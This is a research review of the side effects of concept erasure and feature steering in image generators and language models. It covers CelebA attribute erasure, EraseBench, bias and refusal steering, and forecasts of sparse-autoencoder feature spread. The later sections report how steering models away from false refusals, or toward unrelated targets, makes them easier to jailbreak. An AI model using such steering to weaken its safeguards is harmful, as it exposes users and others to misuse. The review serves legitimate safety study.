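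After the researchers suppressed B, a linear probe could barely detect it (0.508), but a more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.718, down from 0.931. B was still present, but so faint that a little added noise brought the decision-tree probe down to chance.

Samanta and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes B is independent of the other features. If B were correlated with them, training could favour keeping part of it, as with the constructive interference in the Wikipedia autoencoders. Further training on related material might preserve a correlated concept that it would erase if the concept were independent. Nobody has tested this in these networks.

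### Face attributes that occur together

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, directly compared how much erasing an attribute damages other attributes that are strongly or weakly correlated with it. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, and the image network CLIP's 768-number representations of them. They erased each attribute in turn and trained probes to detect ten control attributes before and after, the five most correlated with the erased attribute in the training labels and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated were lipstick (0.80), heavy makeup (0.68), no beard (0.52), attractive (0.45) and five o'clock shadow (0.42). The least correlated, such as narrow eyes and blurry, had correlations of 0.10 or less.

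Their own method, MANCE, trains a small nonlinear network to detect the concept, then repeatedly moves each representation in the direction that weakens the detection. It moves them only along directions in which similar pictures naturally vary. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a correction for differences in variance. The table gives the number of attributes, out of 40, that each method could erase while lowering average accuracy on the five controls by no more than one percentage point.

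| Method | Least correlated controls | Most correlated controls |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 20 |
| LEACE with variance correction | 37 | 12 |
| MANCE++ | 39 | 19 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 20 | 3 |
| Obliviator (another nonlinear method) | 15 | 2 |
| INLP (repeated linear projection) | 40 | 40 |
| IGBP (repeated nonlinear projection) | 36 | 40 |

The LEACE rows are the easiest to interpret, because LEACE makes a single edit, which is tested on both sets of controls. Strongly correlated controls were damaged more often. The last five methods work in stages, and the evaluation used whichever stage erased the most within the limit. INLP and IGBP could stay within the limit by stopping early, so their rows are weak evidence of how much damage a complete erasure would do.

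The damage from LEACE was usually small. With the most correlated controls, 37 of the 40 erasures lowered accuracy by at most three points, and all 40 lowered it by at most five. A one-point limit is also rather noisy with a test set of 300 pictures, because one point is 15 answers across the five controls.

Although correlation separates the two groups of controls, it doesn't predict well which erasures do the most harm. Erasing "male" with LEACE stayed within the one-point limit, even though "male" has a correlation of 0.80 with lipstick. So did erasing "goatee" and "no beard", whose strongest correlation is 0.56. Erasing "blurry" exceeded the limit, although none of its correlations is above 0.18. Erasing "pointy nose", whose strongest correlation is 0.25, was one of the three erasures that exceeded three points. This may be partly because accuracy on a rare attribute can't fall much,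 since always answering "absent" is right most of the time.

LEACE also left much of each concept behind. A nonlinear probe could still tell men from women with an accuracy 37 points above always guessing the more common answer. Avitan and colleagues found the same problem in 13 language models when they erased gender from representations of short biographies. After LEACE, nonlinear probes still identified gender 74% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on profession, which is strongly correlated with gender in these biographies, rose by only 0.2 points on average.

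The harm to a working network is probably at least as large as these results show, because the later layers of a language model cannot adapt to the edited representations as a new probe can. Holstege and colleagues' theorem shows that linear probes can adapt in this way.

Avitan and colleagues used the correlation between two attributes as a proxy for how entangled they are in the representation, and didn't measure the overlap between the attributes' directions. CLIP might store "male" and "lipstick" in well-separated directions even though they are correlated, which would explain why erasing one had so little effect on the other.

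### Erasing "cat" from an image generator

Image generators make side effects easy to see, because one can erase "cat" and then ask for a tiger. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a benchmark for these side effects. They asked a language model for concepts closely related to each target, checked the suggestions by hand, and tested five erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images from each of more than ten prompts per concept and used CLIP to check whether the images showed that concept.

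The five methods change the generator's weights or add small trained modules to it, instead of projecting a direction out of its activations. ESD, for example, fine-tunes the generator to remove the difference that the word "cat" makes to its output. The formula 1 − ρ² therefore doesn't apply directly. After erasing "cat", the shares of correct images were:

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Panther | Tiger | House |
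|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The fall in the "kitten" score is an intended effect, since a kitten is a cat and the benchmark counts a low score there as success. In the other columns, the side effects roughly track similarity to cats. Every method lowered scores for wild cats somewhat, and none affected houses. But similarity of meaning doesn't explain why ESD halved the score for panthers and barely changed the score for tigers.

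The side effects also depend on the method. The share of correct tigers ranged from 0.27 to 0.99, although every method started from the same generator, with the same training data and internal directions. Methods can also differ in which related concept they damage more. When the target was "goat", UCE cut "sheep" from 0.99 to 0.37 and hardly affected "ibex", whereas AdvUnlearn left "sheep" at 0.95 and cut "ibex" from 0.46 to 0.14. No measure of correlation, similarity or overlap in the original generator can predict both results unless it also takes the method into account.

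EraseBench includes a group of pairs that people often mention together, such as sun and moon, lock and key, and cup and saucer. In many pairs, the two objects look quite different. Erasing one member of a pair lowered the other's score by about 19 points on average across the five methods, compared with 16 points for concepts that look like the target. For example, when ESD erased "lock", the score for "key" fell from 0.98 to 0.59. This suggests that occurring together matters as well as looking alike. However, Amara and colleagues didn't count how often the words appear together in the training data, and some of the pairs, such as pen and pencil, also look alike.

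They also added related concepts to the list a method is supposed to preserve. Adding tigers and panthers improved the pictures of related animals but partly brought back the erased cat. If cats and tigers share some of the features the generator uses to draw them, a method can't both delete and keep the shared ones.

### Local damage and fragile concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) mapped side effects more systematically in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts and counted how often an image classifier's top five predictions included the right one.

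Erasing a concept mostly harmed related concepts. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, clearly harmed images of the other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and buildings. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe", which were harmed whichever concept the researchers erased, including "Taylor Swift" and "Van Gogh". The original generator had drawn these two successfully only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector".

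The fragile concepts suggest that the damage may be less local than it appears. A classifier that recognises almost every picture of a fire engine will probably still do so if the pictures get slightly worse, but the same decline could make a concept that the generator can barely draw unrecognisable. The perfect scores for houses in EraseBench could therefore miss small losses. Differences in how much decline each concept can tolerate could also produce some of the asymmetry, even if the underlying disturbance were the same in both directions.

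As in EraseBench, the side effects depended on how the concept was erased. Bui and colleagues also tried replacing the erased concept with something other than an empty prompt. Replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", a related breed, preserved the other concepts better than replacing it with something unrelated. Using a synonym did even less harm but failed to erase the concept properly.

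### Correlation, similarity or overlap

The evidence is strongest for overlap as a cause of damage, but it comes from the smallest networks. Samanta and colleagues set the overlap themselves and kept the features independent, so neither correlation nor meaning could explain the loss of A. Avitan and colleagues measured correlation between labels. The two studies of image generators chose concepts by how they were related in meaning or appearance, and measured neither correlation nor overlap.

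Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, come closest to testing overlap in a large model. Their method, CARE, modifies an existing one, AdaVD, which removes a concept's direction from the internal vectors that carry information from the prompt to the image. CARE tilts the removed direction away from the directions of a small set of other concepts. It removes Σ⁻¹t instead of t, where t is the target concept's original direction and Σ describes how the other concepts' vectors vary.

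The researchers measured the damage to other concepts by FID, a distance between sets of images for which lower is better. When they erased the cartoon dog Snoopy, the tilt lowered the FID for Mickey Mouse from 5.72 to 4.43 and for real dogs from 2.32 to 1.95, and it erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly. The concepts and training data were the same with and without the tilt, so neither correlation nor similarity can explain the improvement. The improvement suggests that part of the original damage came from structure that the target's direction shared with other concepts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the figures for AdaVD come from an earlier evaluation rather than a new run alongside CARE. Most of the damage also remained. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, the tilt preserved other concepts better but erased Mickey less completely.

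Correlation and similarity are therefore best treated as rough guides to where damage may appear. Both identified groups of concepts at greater risk, but neither reliably ranked the damage within those groups. They are also hard to tell apart, since similar things tend to appear in similar texts and pictures. Overlap has a clearer causal role, but a symmetric measure of it, such as the cosine, can't by itself predict the asymmetry that Bui and colleagues found. The cosine also doesn't depend on the erasure method, though the method affected whether most tigers were lost or almost none.

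A decisive experiment would erase many concepts from one large model, record the correlation, similarity and overlap for every pair, and measure the damage with the model's later layers instead of new probes. None of these studies did this, so the relative importance of these three factors in large models remains uncertain.

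## Amplifying features for social bias and for refusal in language models

When a language model is steered while it answers questions, side effects appear in its answers as well as in new probes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first detailed record of how amplifying features one at a time affects other behaviours.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers chose 29 of the millions of features in a sparse autoencoder. Most concerned social groups, discrimination or politics, such as "gender bias awareness" and "political neutrality", but a few were less related, such as "Asian food". An automated method had labelled each feature based on the texts that activate it. The researchers steered one feature at a time by adding a multiple of its direction throughout the question and the answer, with steering factors from −20 to 20.

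They first checked the model's general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. For nearly all the features, accuracy changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Steering the "gender bias awareness" feature at a factor of 12, for example, made the model respond to an unfinished sentence about a nurse with remarks about women in elementary teaching. The range was the same for features with very different labels, which suggests that the loss of ability depended more on the strength of the steering than on what the feature represents.

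All the bias results come from within the band. The researchers used BBQ, a test that measures how much a model's answers follow stereotypes in nine categories, including age, disability, gender and religion. They also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often the model chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer.

Some effects matched the features' labels. Raising the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising the "left-wing ideologies" feature reduced them by 47. But the pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigration itself increased them by only 3.9. The gender bias awareness feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age bias.

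Amplifying either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance. Amplifying the neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, but amplifying the other did not.

### Correlated subjects or narrow labels

Amplifying a feature can affect outputs unrelated to its label for at least two possible reasons. The labelled subject may be correlated with another one in the training data, or the label may be too narrow for what the feature does. Anthropic's study reports neither how often the features occur together nor the angles between their directions, so its results can make one explanation more likely but can't confirm it.

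The link between gender and age bias seems more likely to come from a label that is too narrow. The same feature raised the overall BBQ bias score, so the change in age bias may be part of a general tendency. For the sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model gave versions with "he" and with "she". At a steering factor of 5, the completion used "she" and added that most nurses have historically been women. A feature that gives more weight to what is typical of a group could produce more stereotyped answers about old people as well as women, even if texts about sexism rarely mention ageism.

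The neutrality features may work the same way in reverse. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to determine the answer, so a model that more often replies that it can't tell will score as less biased in every category. It will also get some answerable questions wrong, which could explain the small loss of accuracy.

The link between abortion and immigration is a better candidate for correlation, because American political texts often combine conservative positions on both. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the appendix to the study, found a similar link without any steering. They instructed the model to adopt a view on abortion and then asked it about both subjects:

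| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

Between the two "generally" prompts, anti-abortion answers rose by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, half as much. Amplifying the pro-life feature produced a side effect 43% as large as the intended effect. Prompting doesn't use an extracted direction, so an impure direction can't fully explain the link. The model itself connects the two subjects, either because their directions overlap or because later layers infer one opinion from the other.

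But political correlation doesn't explain the whole table. If it did, the prompt with the strongest support for abortion rights would have produced the fewest anti-immigration answers, but it produced far more than the milder one. No abortion prompt pushed anti-immigration answers much above 50%, which Anthropic treats as neutral. The pro-life feature's increase of 21.6 points would also end close to 50% if the rate started near 25%, as it did for the left-wing feature. So part of the side effect could be that steering weakens the model's preference for its usual answer rather than giving it a new opinion. The "political neutrality" feature fits this explanation, since it raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50% and anti-immigration answers by 24 points, slightly more than the pro-life feature did.

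Labelling probably explains the weak effect of the immigration feature. The feature's full description refers to immigrants taking jobs from native workers, but texts that reject this claim also discuss it. Anthropic warns that such a label identifies the subject of the texts but not the direction in which the feature will change the model's answers.

Chance may also have contributed. There were 319 combinations of 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, and the researchers estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question. The most striking side effects in such a large set are likely to look bigger than they are.

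Prompting also had side effects, since instructions about immigration changed the answers about abortion too. Durmus and colleagues concluded that neither prompting nor steering was clearly better.

### Amplifying refusal

Refusal is a useful comparison because researchers can also test abilities that have no obvious connection to it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 autoencoder features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then tested each feature by clamping it (fixing its value at a constant on every token). Thirteen raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts, and the researchers used the one with the largest effect in their main experiments.

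The table shows results for this feature at two clamp values and for the second most effective feature. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
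| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 65% | 83% |
| Main feature at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 60% | 70% |
| Main feature at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 54% | 36% |
| Second feature at 12 | 79% | 19% | 58% | 55% | 77% |

Steering also helped against attackers who work towards a harmful request over several turns. Their average success rate fell from 56% to 43% at a clamp of 10 and to 33% at 12. A system prompt about safety lowered it to 29% and left benchmark accuracy almost unchanged.

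We would expect correlated features to cause the extra refusals of safe prompts, because safe and unsafe requests often share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" The loss of mathematical ability is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the problems and getting them wrong. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects with no harmful content. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without steering had little effect, so poor reconstruction was not the main cause.

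Part of the fall in MMLU scores may reflect a change in how the model chose among the options, since the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. That can't explain the fall in GSM8K scores, because GSM8K requires the model to write out its own solution.

To find out whether refusal was a special case, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy. Accuracy fell at least as much as it had with refusal, and the model made up facts, including that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. There is no reason to expect refusal and philosophy to have the same correlates, so the damage to unrelated abilities probably came from forcing a large constant into the activations. The amount of damage still depended on the direction. At the same clamp value, the second refusal feature lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points and the main one lowered it by 47,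 though equal clamp values may not disrupt the model equally.

The philosophy feature also changed refusal. In a sample of 250 prompts, clamping it at 12 lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%, so the model almost stopped distinguishing between them. The researchers had identified the feature from its activity during a refusal. Based on that co-occurrence, one would have expected clamping it to increase refusals of both kinds.

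Weaker steering did much less damage to benchmark scores. When the researchers clamped both refusal features at 4, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by only 3 points and the other two benchmarks rose slightly. In the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying one feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 12% and lowered MMLU from 68% to 59%.

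### Before and after fine-tuning

These experiments steered models already fine-tuned to act as assistants. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed the stereotyped behaviour in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. A summary score can hide this difference because it may show that outputs changed without showing which ones.

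A fine-tuned model and its base model learned from the same pretraining text, so if steering has different side effects in the two, correlations in that text can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning data may add its own correlations, or fine-tuning may change how the network represents features it already had. Raedler and colleagues favour the second explanation. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions, and that this entangles the representations of unrelated behaviours. One could test this by whitening the activations and checking whether steering becomes more precise.

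Steering may also fail to carry over to newer reasoning models, which go through another stage of training. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (2026) studied cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. In a Llama model, steering moved the rate of tempting wrong answers between 31% and 69% without making the text incoherent. The same kind of steering worked poorly in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a reasoning model. This result concerns steering's intended effect rather than its side effects, but it also suggests that later training can change a direction's influence.

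### Three tests of specificity

O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying refusal made a model refuse safe requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied the opposite intervention, which makes a model stop refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They say an intervention is specific if it changes only its target, and they divide specificity into three kinds:

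- General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means preserving properties closely related to the target. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means preserving those related properties when the inputs change, for example when somebody adds a jailbreak, a text designed to get around the model's safeguards.

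Control specificity is the most direct test of side effects on correlated features. False and justified refusals use the same wording and respond to similar requests, so a vector that weakens one could easily weaken the other. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, only two included a test of control specificity, and none included a test of robust specificity.

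They compared five steering methods on four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows results before and after steering with the difference of means. The safety scores are 1 minus a harmfulness score from a separate classifier, so higher is better.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
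|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The other methods had similar results. They mostly preserved general abilities, though one method clearly reduced them on Qwen. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method, and by at most 0.10. When the requests used jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30.

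The good results on the second test are weaker evidence than they seem, because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests on a validation set. They had therefore tuned the intervention to protect this correlate on this kind of request. They had also included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples, but the results on all three tests were similar when they left those examples out.

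One of the five methods directly reduces the overlap between false refusal and justified refusal. It estimates a direction for each, subtracts from the false-refusal direction some or all of its component along the other, and ablates what remains. In Llama 8B, this method lowered safety by only 0.03 on plain harmful requests but by 0.25 on jailbreaks. Reducing the overlap therefore didn't protect justified refusal on inputs unlike those used to find its direction.

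To find the reason, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A push towards compliance would therefore move many of the jailbreak requests across the boundary between refusing and answering. Plain harmful requests start farther from that boundary, so the same push may leave the model's answer unchanged. If this explanation is right, the second test fails to detect a disturbance that is already present.

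The same pattern appeared after the researchers steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models could still answer from memory when given no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often than it had before steering.

Steering can also weaken safety when its target has no obvious connection to safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for following an output format, truthfulness and reasoning also made models easier to jailbreak, and that steering could raise attack success rates above 80%. Fewer false refusals and weaker safeguards are plausibly correlated, but it is much less clear why output formatting would be correlated with weaker safeguards. Someone who chose tests for the formatting vector by listing the natural correlates of formatting would probably have left out safety.

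## Forecasting the side effects of 1,200 sparse autoencoder features

People who test only for the side effects they expect will miss others, so a forecast before steering would help. In June 2026, Duan tested whether easily computed statistics about a sparse autoencoder feature could provide one. The study covered 300 features in each of four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The forecasts are about how cleanly a single feature steers, not which behaviours will change.

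### Outcomes and predictors

Each intervention added one feature's decoder direction d_f, with strength α = 1, to the activations at the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage.

Duan steered each feature on passages that activated it strongly, passages that barely activated it, and random passages. The study recorded two outcomes:

- Stability is how consistently steering changes the model's output. It is the average cosine between the change in the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token) in one passage and the average change over all the passages.
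- Spread is the number of features in a later layer whose strength changes by more than 0.05. Duan counted these in a fixed panel of frequently active features from a second sparse autoencoder, one to four layers further on.

Spread doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If amplifying "Dallas" activates "Texas", that counts.

The predictors came from four families, all measured before steering:

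- Decoder geometry includes the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between its direction and the nearest other directions in the dictionary.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- Co-activation statistics describe how many other features fire with it, and how evenly the joint firing is distributed among them.
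- Direct-logit statistics describe how the direction would change the output scores if it skipped all the remaining layers.

The motivation is the first-order formula from earlier, applied to every later feature j:

Δφ_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)·d_f.

Spread is then roughly the number of features for which the absolute value of this product is greater than 0.05. Calculating every gradient would take a lot of computation, so crowding and co-activation serve as quicker substitutes. A direction with many close neighbours, or a feature that fires with many others, is more likely to affect other features. However, an inactive feature has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change even if the push is strong enough to activate it.

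### Geometry against co-activation

Duan fitted a linear regression to four fifths of the features and used it to predict the outcomes for the remaining fifth, repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column combines all the predictors except activation strength.

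| Model | Outcome | Geometry | Activation strength | Co-activation | Direct logit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Stability | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small | Spread | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Spread | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
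| Gemma-2-2B | Spread | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stability | 0.37 | −0.02 | not reported | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spread | 0.54 | 0.25 | not reported | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Side effects were therefore partly predictable. How often a feature fires was almost useless as a predictor by itself, with a correlation of at most 0.14 in these eight cases. Geometry alone predicted them better than co-activation alone in five of the six comparisons the table allows. The exception was spread in Pythia.

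No single statistic was the best predictor in every model. In GPT-2, crowding was best, with a rank correlation of 0.47 with spread. In Pythia, the size of the direct effect on the logits was best for spread (0.39), and more crowded features were less stable (−0.36). In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector was best, with a correlation of 0.35 with stability. In Llama, the direct effect on the logits was best for spread (0.46) and the length of the decoder direction was best for stability (0.37).

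Some of these differences may come from the set-up. Pythia-70M has only six layers, and Duan steered it just before the last layer, so the direct path to the output makes up much of the remaining network. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, unlike those of the other three models, so adding a longer one changes the activations more. Length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in Llama's logits. When Duan divided spread by the size of that change, the combined forecast for Llama fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

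### What the co-activation result implies

Co-activation, the study's most direct measure of correlation in the data, predicted spread only weakly. It should have predicted spread well if correlation were the main cause of side effects and having more correlates meant disturbing more features.

This is evidence against using co-activation as the only predictor, but it is weaker evidence against correlation as a cause. Duan used two or three summary statistics per feature, which measure how widely a feature co-fires but not which features it co-fires with. Spread is also a total, so it doesn't identify the features that moved. Steering a feature for "January" might disturb exactly the few features correlated with it, and neither the summary statistics nor the spread would show this. A better test would check, pair by pair, whether the features that move are those that usually fire with the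 steered feature. Duan's steering runs produced the necessary measurements, but the paper reports only totals.

Co-activation was also harder to measure. The average feature fired on 1–2% of the 2,048 passages, so its co-activation statistics are based on only about 20 to 35 passages. Geometry is computed directly from the dictionary's weights and has no sampling error. This difference may explain some of geometry's advantage.

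In a few tests, co-activation did at least as well as geometry. Duan also recorded an "effective" number of moved features, apparently a measure of how widely the change is spread. Co-activation predicted this number better than geometry did in GPT-2 (0.21 against −0.10) and Pythia (0.28 against −0.02), and equally well in Gemma. For Llama, Duan reports results for co-activation by itself only for stability, after removing the part of stability that effect size and natural activation explain. Co-activation reached 0.21 and geometry 0.15. Co-activation therefore seems to carry some information that geometry lacks.

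### Choosing features that steer cleanly

A forecast is more useful if it can identify good features before anyone steers them. Duan trained the regression on some features and ranked the rest by predicted cleanliness, meaning high stability and low spread relative to the size of the effect. Duan then steered the top and bottom groups, each with 25 to 32 features, on new passages. The GPT-2 forecast used only geometry, and the other forecasts used the combined predictors.

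| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Spread per unit of effect, clean | Spread per unit of effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability were statistically significant in GPT-2 and Pythia, and the differences in spread were significant in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. Llama had the largest reduction in spread, at 26% for the same effect. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2, though this was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, and only 4% in Gemma. Stability scores for Gemma and Llama were low in both groups, so even features forecast to be clean changed the output in quite different ways from one passage to the next.

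Duan then repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary of 128,000 features instead of 32,000 and the same model, layers and passages. The combined predictors still beat frequency by a similar margin (0.42 on average, down from 0.45), but choosing features became less reliable. The clean group's advantage in spread shrank to 0.25 against 0.29 and was no longer significant. Selection by geometry alone had reduced spread with the smaller dictionary, but with the larger one the features it picked as clean did slightly worse on both outcomes. Selection by direct-logit statistics improved stability but not spread.

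The network was identical in both runs, so its internal geometry can't explain the change. A forecast of a feature's side effects therefore depends partly on the dictionary the feature comes from.

### Overlap without shared meaning

Duan's crowding score summarises a feature's overlaps in one number. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, examined individual pairs of features instead. They looked for pairs in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions, and tested whether steering one feature would make the model express the other.

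They measured the overlap between two features by the cosine between their decoder directions. To compare meanings, they had a language model describe each feature, converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped similar ones. The feature they steered always came from a different group than the target. They sampled 480 targets and about 7,200 interfering features in GPT-2, and 180 targets and about 2,700 interfering features in Pythia, in five bands of overlap from 0–0.1 up to 0.4–1. The outcome was how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted towards words that strongly activate the target.

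Steering shifted the output further towards the target when the overlap was larger, even in regressions that controlled for the remaining similarity in meaning. In Pythia, for example, steering with a feature for certain surnames made place names more likely after "In the next week, we will go to". The probability of "Berlin" rose by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2.

The design shows more about the possible effects of overlap than about its usual effects. Gong and colleagues tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the best result for each sentence, which exaggerates the effect of ordinary steering, although the random baseline had the same advantage. Large overlaps are also uncommon. In one typical layer of Pythia, 85.5% of feature pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.1. The effects in GPT-2 were about a hundred times weaker than in Pythia, and about ten times weaker after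 they excluded targets that didn't respond even to their own direction.

The researchers also steered with a different kind of vector, gradients computed from words that activate the interfering features. The effects were about ten times larger but depended much less on the overlap between the dictionary directions. A vector can therefore strongly affect an unrelated target for reasons that the cosine doesn't capture.

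Features that are unrelated in meaning may also be correlated. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for hidden connections in 459,229 pairs that overlapped in both networks, and at least one model found a connection in 27.7% of them. Some of these connections are correlations in text, though the researchers didn't measure how often the paired features occur together. One pair joined a feature for imprisonment with one for statistics, which often appear in the same articles. Another joined playing cards with economics papers, apparently because of an author named Card. Neither model found a link between "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, but the researchers suggest that the two may occur together in writing about the composer's deafness.

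Gong and colleagues found that some of the overlaps carry over to other models. They took words that activate features overlapping with place features in the two small models and put them before prompts for Llama-3.1-70B. Place names entered the model's top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random words and 37.2% for words that activate place features themselves. For colours, the difference from random words was not significant. Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers learned much more similar geometry when correlations linked all the classes, so the partial transfer between language models may be a sign that some seemingly unrelated pairs are correlated in the training data.

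### When a single feature contains its correlates

Both experiments assume that each dictionary direction represents one feature. This can be false when features are correlated, because a sparse autoencoder trained on them may learn directions that mix them.

Feature hedging is one way this happens. Chanin and colleagues found that when a dictionary has too few entries, a single entry can blend features. Steering with the blended entry from their two-feature example would strengthen the second feature about a quarter as much as the first, even though the features' directions are orthogonal.

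Feature absorption can happen even when there are enough entries. Suppose a text about dogs is always also about animals, and the network stores "animal" and "dog" in orthogonal directions w_P and w_C of length one. An accurate dictionary would describe a dog text with two active entries of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But the "dog" entry could instead point along

(w_P + w_C)/√2

and be active with strength √2, while the "animal" entry stays silent. The reconstruction is exactly the same, but it uses one entry instead of two and has a total strength of 1.41. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours this solution.

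Adding α times the new "dog" direction strengthens "dog" and "animal" by 0.71α each. The network still represents "animal" on dog texts, but setting the "animal" entry to zero has no effect on them because the entry is already zero.

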